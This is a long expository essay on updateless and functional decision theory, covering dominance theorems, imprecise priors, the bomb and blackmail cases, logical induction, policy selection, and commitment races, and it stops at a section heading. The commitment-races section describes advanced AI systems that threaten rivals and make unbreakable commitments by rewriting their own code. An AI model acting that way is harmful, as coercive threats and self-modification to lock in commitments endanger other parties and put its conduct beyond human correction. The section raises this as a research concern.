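The best reply to Nesov is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which requires the agent to make only one choice. *Statistical Decision Theory* (Rougier 2015) proves it for finite problems. Suppose each policy has a known payoff in each possible state of the world. One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. By the theorem, if no other policy or random mixture of policies dominates a policy, then that policy maximizes expected payoff under some prior that gives every state a positive probability. The converse is also true, since a dominating policy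 would have a higher expected payoff under any such prior.

For example, suppose there are two states and three policies. The first policy pays 4 in state one and 0 in state two, the second pays 0 and 4, and the third pays 3 in both. If *p* is the probability of state one, the policies have expected payoffs of 4*p*, 4(1 − *p*) and 3, so the third is best whenever *p* is between 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose instead that the third policy pays only 1 in both states. Neither of the others dominates it, because each pays 0 in one state. But an even mixture of the first two pays 2 on average in both states, so the mixture dominates the third policy, and no value of *p* makes the third best.

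The proof is geometric. Each policy is a point, with its payoff in state one on the horizontal axis and its payoff in state two on the vertical. Mixtures of policies fill the area between the points. An undominated policy lies on the upper right edge of this area, where a straight line can touch the area without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the relative weights of the two states.

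Demski argued in *Complete Class* (2018) that this is a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory than the better-known arguments. The agent only has to avoid a policy when another would serve it better whatever the facts are, and its choice need not be consistent with any other choice.

The theorem is only a partial answer to Nesov, though, because it assumes that in each state a coin toss between two policies is worth the average of their payoffs. An agent that strictly prefers the toss to either policy would reject this assumption. The theorem therefore gives a reason to weigh *states* as if by a prior, but only for an agent that already treats known odds as expected utility requires.

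The theorem also leaves open which prior to use. In counterfactual mugging, neither paying nor refusing dominates the other, because paying does better if the coin lands tails and refusing does better if it lands heads. Refusing is best under any prior that makes heads likely enough, so the theorem does not rule it out.

A symmetrical version of the game is worse for an agent that refuses to pay. In this version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $1,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

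| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $900 | $900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $1,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $1,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

An updateful agent that treats its answer on the other side of the coin as fixed will save $100 by refusing to pay, whichever side it sees. It therefore never pays and gets nothing, when it could have had $900 for certain. No prior over the coin makes this the best policy. This is a better argument for updatelessness than the original game, because the agent doesn't have to accept a loss in one world for the sake of another.

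Even so, being dominated is not always a decisive objection. Rougier points out that statisticians can reasonably keep using a dominated method while nobody knows which method dominates it. An agent with limited time to search through policies could defend using a dominated policy on the same grounds.

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights mean. One agent might give two states equal weight because it thinks them equally likely. Another might give state one a probability of 0.8 and state two 0.2, but care four times as much about what happens in state two. Both agents will choose the same policies. In the original mugging, an updateless agent still gives tails a weight of one half after seeing heads. That weight cannot be its current belief, but it could express a belief the agent used to hold, or how much it cares about what would have happened on tails. Someone without that concern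 can accept the theorem and still keep the $100.

### Preferences with gaps

The theorem also assumes that the agent can rank any two payoffs. Elliott Thornley objects to this assumption in *There are no coherence theorems*. Thornley examined the theorems that writers on AI safety had cited and found that none proves their frequent claim that any agent that doesn't act like an expected-utility maximiser will pursue dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage establish when preferences fit expected utility, but they don't concern domination. Dutch book arguments, which describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern domination, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are complete and transitive.

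*Completeness* means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In Thornley's example, an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a gap in its preferences.

An agent with gaps might swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, and so end up with something worse than it started with. But it doesn't have to make the second swap. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it knows in advance which trades are coming, this rule prevents every loss of this kind and never makes it act against a preference.

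The main reply is that one should judge whole strategies by the outcomes they lead to. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent either the egg or the album, and someone then offers to swap it for the other item plus a dollar. The agent has no preference between keeping and swapping, and Thornley's rule allows it to keep what it has. Always keeping gives it an even chance of each item. Always swapping would give it the same chances and an extra dollar whichever item it ends up with, so by its own preferences always swapping is the better plan.

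To find that plan, the agent has to coordinate its choices across both results of the toss, as an updateless agent does. In this problem, it will then act as if it had an exchange rate between eggs and albums, but its preferences may still have gaps. It could also plan to swap only the egg, which guarantees it the album, and its preferences don't rank that plan against always swapping. Thornley is therefore right that these theorems don't show that every capable agent must maximize expected utility. The reply shows only that gaps leave an agent worse off if it deals with its choices one at a time.

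### Planning without a single prior

Some agents can rank all their options but have a range of priors instead of one. A cautious agent of this kind may judge each option by whichever prior in the range makes it look worst. *The Price of Relearning*, by Yanç (2026), gives a small example in which such an agent plans one thing and later does another.

The state is either high or low, and the agent's priors for high range from 0.3 to 0.7. The agent then receives a signal, which is right 80 percent of the time, that the state is high. Updating every prior gives a range of about 0.63 to 0.90. If the agent instead builds a new range around its latest best estimate, that range might be 0.7 to 0.9. The agent can take a safe payoff of 0.3 or a bet that pays 1 if the state is high and loses 1 if it is low. Under the updated range, the bet's lowest expected payoff is about 0.26, so the earlier self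 plans to take the safe payoff. Under the rebuilt range, the lowest is 0.4, so the later self bets.

Yanç argues that the agent can handle every piece of evidence correctly and still replace the standard by which it judged its plan. This is hard to avoid for an agent that wants its range to narrow as it learns. If evidence can be arbitrarily weak and can favour any state over any other, then, under some technical conditions, no rule for building ranges can simultaneously keep more than one prior in the range, always match the updated earlier range, and converge on a single true model.

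In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park note that an agent may also want to abandon its plan when it faithfully updates every prior instead of rebuilding the range. Suppose Yanç's agent can bet on either state after either signal. Betting on whichever state the signal indicates wins 80 percent of the time in both states, so under every prior this plan is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the agent plans to bet. But once a signal arrives, the worst prior in the updated range makes the bet worth only 0.26, and the agent prefers the safe 0.3. The same happens after the opposite signal, with a different prior as the worst one. The agent's preference changes because no single prior makes the whole plan bad, but after each signal some prior makes the bet look worse than the safe option.

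An agent that keeps to its plan gets 0.6 on average. It behaves like someone with a single prior of one half, who would be 80 percent confident in the signal and bet. This fits the complete class theorem, although the agent never adopted that prior.

Lim and Park prove a similar result for statisticians who choose rules by their worst-case performance and use no prior. Once the data arrive, such a rule prescribes what a Bayesian would do after starting from a *least favourable prior*, roughly the one that makes the problem hardest. That prior depends on the problem and needn't match anything the statistician believes. Lim and Park therefore suggest asking whether it would be reasonable to act as if one believed it after seeing the data. Often it would not be, as when a drug regulator rejects a drug that meets all its published conditions, or a researcher drops the estimator she had committed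 to because its results turn out too noisy.

They propose choosing rules as a sophisticated chooser would, by predicting what one will want after each possible result, so that the rule and the later preferences always agree. In the betting example, however, the sophisticated agent foresees its own caution and settles for 0.3, half of what the other agent gets. Both agents are dynamically consistent, and the example alone doesn't determine whether an agent should follow the plan or the later caution.

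### The bomb in the left-hand box

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) presents a case with much higher stakes. The paper criticizes a theory developed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that is closely related to updateless decision theory. An agent following this theory considers what would happen if the algorithm it runs gave one output or another.

The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only because it predicted that she would take the right one. It left a note explaining this. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases.

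Functional decision theory and updateless decision theory both recommend the left box. If her policy on seeing a bomb is to take the right box, she will almost certainly lose $100, whereas if it is to take the left box, there will almost certainly be no bomb and she will pay nothing. Judged before she sees the boxes, the left box is better unless burning to death is worse for her than losing $10²⁶. People accept far greater risks of death when they drive across town to save $100.

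MacAskill considers the recommendation absurd because the agent can see the bomb. He proposes a principle of *guaranteed payoffs*, under which someone who is certain which state the world is in and what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest utility. Causal and evidential decision theory both satisfy this principle and recommend the right-hand box.

Schwarz had already made a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), after refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you will never be in such a position again. According to functional decision theory, you should refuse, because someone who would refuse is unlikely to be blackmailed in the first place. Schwarz calls such recommendations "insane", because you can no longer avoid being blackmailed. But he admits that this is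 a weak objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Defenders answer that the woman with the bomb is like a gambler who lost a bet despite odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour. They say the bet was still a good one, and that losing it doesn't show otherwise. But the comparison is incomplete, because the woman can still take the right box, whereas a gambler who has lost usually has no choice left to make.

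In a different bet, a good predictor offers you $2 against your $1 on a fair coin, but will pay up only if it predicts that you would pay when you lose. Being someone who pays is worth 50 cents on average. Once you have lost, though, you know exactly what each act will bring, so under the principle of guaranteed payoffs you should keep your dollar. Anyone known to follow the principle will therefore never collect on such a bet. Most people would probably pay, though perhaps because they think they owe the money.

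The bomb case also depends on a very unusual prior. Suppose the woman had originally thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the "predictor" was a fraud who plants bombs regardless of what people will do. Taking the left box then saves her $100 in nearly every case but kills her in one case in a million. Even an updateless agent should take the right box if she values her life at more than about $100 million. Someone who saw the bomb would have good reason to suspect a fraud, which may be part of why taking the left box seems absurd. The possibility of fraud doesn't answer MacAskill's objection, because his description excludes it, but it makes the intuition less reliable as evidence.

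### Judging acts and judging policies

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that agents who follow functional decision theory get more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better, but people known to refuse may do better overall because they face fewer blackmailers. An engineer designing an agent for its whole lifetime would care about how it does overall, but even she should avoid functional decision theory in a world where someone punishes agents that use it.

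In another of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. So he has children, and his life is worse than a causal reasoner's would be in his position. A defender could answer that this comparison includes only people who exist, even though the man wanted his policy to secure his existence.

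Schwarz would rather change what the agent cares about. A causal reasoner who is too proud will refuse to pay blackmail, and one who cares about her twin as much as herself will cooperate with that twin in a prisoner's dilemma. He concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with functional decision theory. His proposal explains how people come to carry out threats and keep promises even when doing so leaves them worse off, but the designer has to give the agent new values for each kind of situation.

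MacAskill distinguishes between evaluating acts and evaluating dispositions, rules or characters. Perhaps the best disposition leads to taking the left box, while the best act is still to take the right one. Updateless and updateful theories could then both be right, because they would be evaluating different things.

Demski rejects this compromise in *Coherent Care*. He argues that an agent is a collection of related decisions that work toward a shared purpose, like the parts of an animal, and that good advice should not set those decisions against each other. The woman's earlier self would have paid nearly $100 to stop her from taking the right box, so advice to take it puts her earlier and later selves in conflict. Demski's view also gives Nesov's single choice something to be coherent with, because the agent's decisions in different situations count as separate again, even though one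 policy governs them all.

Demski's other argument is that a decision problem should describe how *any* decision procedure would fare in it. Over a trillion trillion runs of the bomb problem, a procedure that takes the left box would burn about once and otherwise pay nothing, while one that takes the right box would pay $100 nearly every time. If we judge procedures by their average performance, taking the left box is better. But someone who accepts guaranteed payoffs will not judge the woman's act by that average, so the case for taking the left box depends more on the argument from shared purpose. That argument is weaker when the earlier and later selves want different things, as Demski admits they may.

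People who take the right box can still keep to their plans. Sylvester Kollin has pointed out that a sophisticated chooser is dynamically consistent too. Soto, who had called the standard theories dynamically unstable, replied that by a stable theory he meant one whose followers never need to bind themselves. Kollin thought this sounded question-begging. The definition does assume that needing to bind oneself is a defect, but the sophisticated chooser can hardly say that only other people see it as one, since she would have paid to bind herself before the prediction.

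Demski acknowledges that updateless decision theory has a drawback that its rivals don't. Causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's current beliefs and options, plus some information about causes for the causal theory. An updateless agent also needs a prior, which the decision problem doesn't supply. Whoever specifies that prior has to decide, among other things, which mathematical truths it already contains.

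## Being updateless about mathematics, 2009–2024

Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so every prior already contains all of them. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, point out that the dominant theories of rational choice assume *logical omniscience*, meaning that an agent facing a decision can do every relevant calculation. Real agents can't do them all. Someone who knows what pi is may not know whether its trillionth digit is even, and until she works it out she can reasonably bet on it as she would on a coin toss.

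Her uncertainty is *logical*, because calculation alone would remove it. Dai's 2009 agent already had to handle such uncertainty, using a "mathematical intuition" that Dai left unspecified.

### Omega and the digits of pi

Omega can play its game with a digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks for $100 if the digit is even, and if the digit is odd, it pays $1,000 to an agent it predicts would have paid. To show that it didn't pick a digit it knew to be even, Omega can ask the agent for a random number before explaining the game and use the digit at that position. An agent that considers even and odd equally likely values a policy of paying at $450, as it did with the coin.

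But the agent can calculate the digit without being told it. An updateful agent that does so before deciding whether to pay will refuse if the digit is even, which costs it $450 on average. An updateless agent can do the calculation and still pay, as long as it judges policies by a prior that leaves the digit uncertain. It then pays for the benefit of a world where the digit is odd. Unlike a world where the coin landed tails, that world was never possible, because it contains a contradiction.

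The digit may also be worth knowing, for instance if a quiz show host asks for it. An agent that could foresee every use of the digit could plan to use it for the quiz and ignore it when dealing with Omega, but Soto thinks agents rarely have such foresight. He sees a general trade-off between learning, which helps an agent respond well to its situation, and the strategic advantage of acting as if it had not learned. The trade-off arises separately for each fact the agent might work out.

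### Paying forever

Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* makes the payment harder to accept by repeating it. Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid. Under the agent's prior from before the toss, paying in any given week has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. An updateless agent therefore pays for as long as Omega keeps asking.

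Demski then replaces the coin with a single digit of pi. After a hundred weeks, the agent has spent $10,000 because of a digit it may have known for nearly two years, and it will keep paying. Demski suspects that by then many readers will feel they are wasting money on an unreal world.

The agent hasn't miscalculated, so any mistake must lie in its prior. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in, and such a prior gives some weight to very strange worlds. Demski imagines a Lizard World whose inhabitants reward anyone whose policy is to behave updatefully on Earth. Suppose the agent's prior gives this world a probability of one in a million, and the reward is worth $1 billion. Judged by that prior, refusing to pay Omega is worth $1,000, while paying is worth only about $450. The agent will therefore refuse Omega on Earth, even after a lifetime of evidence that it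 lives there.

A defender of updatelessness can answer that an agent has no better guide than its own prior. Demski replies with a case in which designers want an AI to use the human prior but can't tell which of two candidates that is. They would want the AI to find out, rather than give weight to both forever because it started out unsure. Similarly, people who are still working out which prior to trust have a reason not to commit permanently to the one they have.

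He therefore suggests a requirement he calls *eventual learning*. At time *t*, the agent judges policies by its probabilities after updating on everything it had learned by some earlier time *f(t)*, where *f(t)* grows without limit. For example, an agent might always judge policies by what it knew a year ago. If Omega kept asking for money over the same coin toss, the agent would pay for a year and then stop. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying forever, because each toss would be less than a year old when Omega asked for the money.

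Such an agent still has a reason to modify itself. In the first week it can foresee that it will stop paying after a year. By its current standard every later payment is worth $4,950, so it would want to commit itself to paying forever. Demski doesn't claim that eventual learning is a true norm of rationality. He also knew of no proof that a fully updateless agent would leave itself unchanged. Demski and colleagues took up that question in 2025.

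### Beliefs set by a market

An agent that judges policies by a mathematically ignorant prior needs sensible probabilities for statements it hasn't checked. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a way to produce them, called *logical induction*. They imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. The traders are all the strategies that a reasonably fast program could carry out. The market sets its prices so that no trader who risks only a limited amount can make an unlimited profit.

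Suppose the market kept pricing shares in "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents for successive distant digits of pi. A trader could sell one share for each digit and would have to pay out $1 on about one in ten. It would make an average of 10 cents a share, and its total profit would grow without limit. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits better. The market's prices thus come to reflect patterns in mathematics long before the market can do the calculations to settle each case.

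If the price is wrong only for the first million digits, though, the trader can make at most $200,000, and the market still meets the condition. Early prices can therefore be almost arbitrary, which is a serious problem for an updateless agent that takes its prior from the market. If the agent freezes the prices early, they will not reflect Omega's digit, but they may also be badly wrong about everything else. If it freezes them late, a share in "the digit is even" will cost nearly $1 whenever the digit is even, and a policy of paying will look like a loss of $100.

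Hiding all proofs from the market doesn't keep it suitably ignorant. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* considers a version that starts out unsure even which mathematical theory it is dealing with. A short program can generate the digits of pi, but a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it takes a longer description, so the inductor gives it a much lower probability. Once the inductor has seen enough early digits, it can predict the later ones, even if nobody has told it that they belong to pi. In the essay's terms, this approach lacked *logical updatelessness*.

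### Policy selection

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski gave early and late prices different jobs. An agent with time to run the market for *n* steps first runs it for a much smaller number, *f(n)*. It uses those early prices to choose a policy, which is a program that will take the late prices as input and return an action:

π* = the π with the highest E_early[u given π], and the action is π*(late prices).

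In the pi game, the early price of "the digit is even" is about 50 cents, so the agent chooses a policy of paying. By the time it acts, the late prices may show that the digit is certainly even, but the policy doesn't depend on that price, though it can depend on others. If the early prices leave open whether Omega is honest, for example, the policy can be to pay only if the late prices indicate that Omega is probably honest. The early beliefs therefore have to be right about which later beliefs the agent should act on, but not about Omega itself.

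This procedure also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Such an agent can simulate the predictor to find out whether the opaque box is full. It will then want to take both boxes, which even a weak predictor can foresee. If the agent instead chooses its policy by a calculation short enough for the predictor to reproduce, it will choose to take only the opaque box, and the predictor will fill it. An agent that uses policy selection also refuses to pay the honest researcher who writes about a possible scandal, because paying him doesn't make the scandal less likely.

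How well this works depends on where the agent puts the cut-off between the early and late stages. Suppose Omega might use either a digit that takes a day to calculate or one that takes ten minutes. The table shows the agent's response when the digit is even and Omega asks for money, assuming the agent's early beliefs are at least good enough for it to understand the game.

| Early stage | Digit that takes a day | Digit that takes ten minutes | Beliefs that choose the policy |
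|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | Pays | Pays | May be close to arbitrary |
| One hour | Pays | Refuses | Better |
| One week | Refuses | Refuses | Better still |

With a one-minute cut-off, the agent benefits from ignorance in both games, but it has to choose every policy after only a minute's thought. Demski accepts that this is a real trade-off, writing that to pay on digits that are easier to calculate, "you have to accept crazier possibilities". He calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on where to put the cut-off.

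Richard Ngo asked in a comment whether an even earlier stage could decide how the early stage should choose. Soto replied that each added stage gives more protection against knowing too much, but makes the agent rely more on the silly decisions of the earliest stage. He thought the problem has no general solution because, unless an agent has a lucky prior, it can't tell whether its beliefs at a given cut-off have taken in too little or too much without already having done the thinking. He thought researchers should study the beliefs people actually have and the situations agents actually face.

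In one of Demski's problems, moving the cut-off probably doesn't help. His agent learns what its policies lead to by occasionally trying one at random. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of these experiments, and otherwise the bridge is safe. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, and the bridge would blow up. So if the statement "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem the agent can therefore prove it. As long as the early stage grows with *n*, it will eventually be long enough to find this proof, and from then on the agent avoids a bridge it could have crossed safely. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments.

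### What if pi had been different?

In *Doubts about Updatelessness*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor questioned whether ignorance of the digit is an advantage. An agent that knows the digit is odd can adopt a policy of paying without losing money, because Omega will never ask it to pay, and it may still collect the $1,000. If it knows the digit is even, it can refuse. Over many digits, an agent that knew each one would average $500, compared with $450 for an ignorant agent that always pays.

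Whether this works depends on how Omega predicts the agent's choice. When the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done had it been even. If Omega imagines an agent that still believes the digit is odd, it predicts that the agent would pay. If it imagines an agent that has correctly calculated the even digit, it predicts a refusal and pays nothing.

Diffractor argues that neither prediction is right, because no mathematical world exists in which that digit is even. To imagine one consistently, Omega would have to change the result of every method of calculating pi, then everything connected with those methods, and eventually all of mathematics. In practice it could alter only the calculations it recognised in the agent's program. Two agents that know the same digit might then receive different payments because one calculates it in a way Omega doesn't notice. Diffractor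 concludes that the problem is unfair and that what matters is controlling the computation the predictor runs, rather than caring about impossible worlds.

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* has a similar gap. It offers a substitute for updatelessness that assumes a trustworthy account of what an agent would have achieved with a different strategy. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that nobody had a fully satisfactory account of this for a fixed program.

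This criticism doesn't apply to versions of the problem in which the predictor is merely uncertain, and so doesn't have to imagine any false mathematics. In Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent chooses between 5 and 10. The agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, but a predictor that is otherwise much more powerful considers the two values equally likely. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large extra reward if the predictor expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0. With a reward of 1,000, a policy of taking the 5 on 0 and the 10 on 1 has an expected value of ½ × 5 + ½ × 1,010 = 507.5. An agent that acts on its knowledge of the bit always takes the 10 and gets nothing more.

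Even then, the agent should stay ignorant only of what the predictor varies. In an example from Diffractor, the first of two bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it three times in four. If the second bit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, Omega pays the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid on 0. An agent that always pays expects to gain 50 cents. An agent that looks at the first bit and pays only when that bit is 1 expects ½ × (¾ × $2 − ¼ × $1), or 62.5 cents. This holds if Omega keeps the first bit fixed when it imagines the second one differently, much as it kept the practice tosses fixed in version A of the earlier game.

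Diffractor proves in general that an agent never loses by choosing its policy after learning the facts that the predictor will hold fixed. The proof uses ordinary probability, so it doesn't strictly cover logical induction. The result suggests a principled place for the cut-off, but only for an agent that knows which facts its predictors will hold fixed.

### What to update on

In 2023, Soto and Demski tried to get the benefits of both learning and updatelessness. They built logical induction into a model of an agent that keeps learning mathematics, and wrote a technical report with Alex Appel, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*. Soto says the work only strengthened the case that the trade-off between the two is fundamental, and he came to think that fully getting both benefits is impossible by definition.

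An agent could first learn everything and then decide which information to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, an agent that finds an even digit can decide to use the digit and refuse to pay. If the decision doesn't depend on what it has learned, the agent must be relying on a rule it chose using some less informed prior, so it is being updateless, with all the risks of a poor prior. The theory therefore doesn't determine what to update on, which Soto calls a "free parameter".

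The options also can't all be ranked from less to more updateless. With three facts, *p*, *q* and *r*, an agent can choose to be updateless about any of eight combinations, from none of them to all three. An agent that is updateless only about *p* is neither more nor less updateless than one that is updateless only about *q*. Real agents can't list all the facts they might learn, so they have to adopt a general rule for which new information to update on, without knowing in advance how the rule will apply to most of it.

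In the post series *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) tried to make updateless reasoning practical for agents with limited computing power. Diffractor distinguished observations an agent can plan a response to from those it can't or didn't plan for. Some unplanned observations are unavoidable, because an agent has to calculate what various policies would lead to in order to find a good one, and it can't already have a good plan for responding to the results of those calculations. An agent that has to work out its own policy therefore seems unable to be completely updateless about mathematics.

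Diffractor makes the search manageable by assuming, roughly, that the effects of small changes in different parts of a policy add up. With two actions and two possible observations in each of ten rounds, an agent has about 10⁶¹⁶ policies, and in general each could have unrelated consequences. Diffractor estimates that, under the assumption, about four million numbers are enough to describe the whole environment.

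The agent can then consider its decisions separately. As *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* explains, it weighs an action's ordinary effects on the future, along with its effects on the past and on other branches of events. It also adjusts for the special power of early commitments, which its later self would otherwise neglect. If unusual effects of these kinds are rare, the agent has only a limited budget for actions it takes because of them. The lizards could then distort some but not all of its decisions.

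Before Diffractor's results were published, Soto summarised them as showing that good updateless policies are not that hard to compute and do well in the long run. He added that the results assume that not too much information would harm an agent that learned it. Demski compares assumptions like this to learning theorists' common assumption that the environment contains no deadly traps. Making such an assumption is a sensible way to find out what an agent can learn under favourable conditions, but Omega's weekly visits violate it, and nobody has shown that dealings between powerful agents would satisfy it.

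### Updating on calculations but not on observations

One reader of Soto's essay proposed a simple way to set the free parameter. The agent would update on the results of calculations but stay updateless about observations, so it would pay when Omega used a coin and refuse when Omega used a digit of pi. The reader argued that this rule never discourages clear thinking and still allows cooperation in the predictor problems that are common in the real world. The rule does badly when Omega uses a digit of pi, but the reader saw no reason to expect many such games and thought an agent could prepare for them in other ways, such as building another agent that would pay.

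The claim about clear thinking is too strong. Before working out the digit, this agent expects $450 if it commits to an answer first and nothing if it calculates first, so in this game it has a reason to put off calculating. The proposal therefore depends on such games being rare.

Soto, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, objected that no sharp line separates calculation from observation, though he granted that this might not matter in practice. The reader answered that an agent can update on whatever it calculates internally. That line is clear but has odd results. An agent that calculates the digit will refuse to pay Omega, while one that reads the same digit on a website will pay, because reading is an observation. Another commenter drew the line differently. A mathematical question has only one possible answer, which unlimited computing power would reveal, whereas choosing between consistent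 worlds requires observations. By that test, the digit on the website is mathematics too, and both agents should refuse.

Soto was more concerned that other agents might not follow the rule. If everyone updated on calculations, he would be content to do the same, but an agent that didn't might gain an advantage over those that did. He agreed that Omega's game would not be common, but thought equivalent situations might arise in bargaining. He also doubted that an agent could prepare for them by making a commitment, because it would have to choose one before thinking much about anything. The reader accepted that the rule would lose some value, but asked for a realistic example of bargaining in which being updateless about logic helps. He or she also said Soto's discussion seemed to show it leading to terrible decisions. Soto replied that he was short of time, and gave no example.

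The compromise seems reasonable for an agent that deals mostly with nature, where there is no reward for ignoring a digit of pi. It is riskier between rivals, because working out what an opponent will do is also a calculation, and an agent that always adapts to the result gives its opponent a reason to commit first.

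## Commitment races, 2019–2024

If two agents each have a reason to commit first, each may rush to commit before thinking carefully. Kokotajlo (2019) warned in *The Commitment Races problem* that advanced AI systems could get into such a race, with disastrous results.

His simplest example is the game of Chicken, which the two drivers on the narrow road were playing. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve or crash. Suppose a crash is now much worse than in the earlier version:

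| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Ann goes straight** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

Ann can commit to going straight before she knows anything about Ben. She thinks that with probability *d* he has made no commitment and will swerve, and that otherwise he has already committed to going straight. If she waits instead, she will see what he has done and swerve in either case. Her two options are worth

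Commit: 3d − 10(1 − d) = 13d − 10

Wait: 2d + 1(1 − d) = 1 + d.

Committing is better when *d* is above 11/12, or about 92 percent. If she puts *d* at 0.95, committing is worth 2.35 and waiting 1.95, so she commits. If Ben has the same prior about her, he commits too, and they crash.

As in the earlier version, each driver chose the best policy by its own prior. The result is not an equilibrium, because either driver could have got 1 instead of −10 by swerving. If each committed with probability 1/12, a prior of 11/12 would be accurate, neither would gain by changing, and they would crash about once in 144 games. But two drivers who form their priors separately have no particular reason to arrive at 11/12.

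Kokotajlo considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and it will give in to a credible threat unless doing so would invite many more threats. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. They would do better as a group if they all learned about the world and each other before committing, but each gains by committing before the others.

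Agents that commit only to resist bullies can also fight. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines a fair share by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose Ann and Ben can choose between gains of 0 and 10, 6 and 8, or 10 and 0, or hold a lottery over these. The Nash solution gives Ann 6 and Ben 8, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 6⅔. If Ann insists on 6⅔ and Ben insists on 8, no agreement satisfies both, and each will punish the other as a bully.

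One objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could make an unbreakable commitment by changing its own code, which people can't do. He adds that it might be harder to retaliate against and might care less about its reputation. He also writes that he is not certain the problem is big.

### Why thinking counts as learning

Ann can end up worse off if she finds out about Ben before she commits. If she learns that he has committed, her best response is to swerve, and if he can predict that she will look and then swerve, he has a reason to commit.

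Swerving can look best to her even if she never watches him. She might run a copy of his program, or think through what someone in his position would do, and conclude that he will go straight. For this reason, Kokotajlo says that moving "first" in a commitment race depends on whose choices an agent has already worked out when it makes its own, not on clock time. Soto adds that even thinking about the basic incentives of a game can give a player information it would rather not have had.

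One reader suggested that Ann could wear a blindfold, since Ben gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel if she can't see it. Kokotajlo answered that this is much like making a commitment, because a blindfolded driver commits herself to acting on her prior. If Ann's prior gives Ben a 0.95 probability of swerving, she will go straight, and they will crash if he has committed to going straight too.

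### Two agents that both want to move first

*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) had already described the same difficulty for updateless agents. An updateless agent wants the option of moving first in every game. By its own prior, choosing a policy early can't hurt, because the policy can be to wait and decide later. Moving first gives it an advantage over an updateful opponent that knows its policy. In Chicken, the updateless agent can choose a policy of going straight, and the opponent will swerve.

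If two updateless agents meet, each wants the other to treat its policy as fixed. Each also wants to know how the other would respond to every policy it might choose, but it has to study the other without updating on what it finds. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". A policy is more complicated than a single action and so harder to choose, but an agent that wants others to take its policy into account has less time because it must choose early, and it must also keep the policy easy to predict.

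Demski compares updateless agents to people who write their decisions on slips of paper without looking at each other's. Updateful players must also guess what others will do, but they can use past experience to improve their guesses. Agents that meet only once could imagine playing many rounds and learn from those. But repeated games have a great many equilibria, some very bad for everyone, so the agents would again face the problem of choosing one.

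An updateless agent can coordinate with its own possible selves because they all share its prior. Two different updateless agents are not guaranteed to share a prior. People's beliefs are similar largely because they have spent their lives learning about the same world, but an updateless agent ignores this learning when it chooses a policy. The agents also cannot compare their priors before choosing without learning about each other.

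The comments on Demski's essay include a case where more computing power doesn't help. One reader proposed a program that proves what each of its actions would lead to. In Chicken, it swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. Another reader would go straight against this program even if it had far more computing power and could simulate its human opponent, expecting it to predict this and swerve. The first reader came to agree, because a program with consistent axioms can't prove that a person will swerve when he won't, so it swerves.

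*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) still listed commitment races among the open problems that updateless decision theory had revealed.

### Refusing to reward commitments

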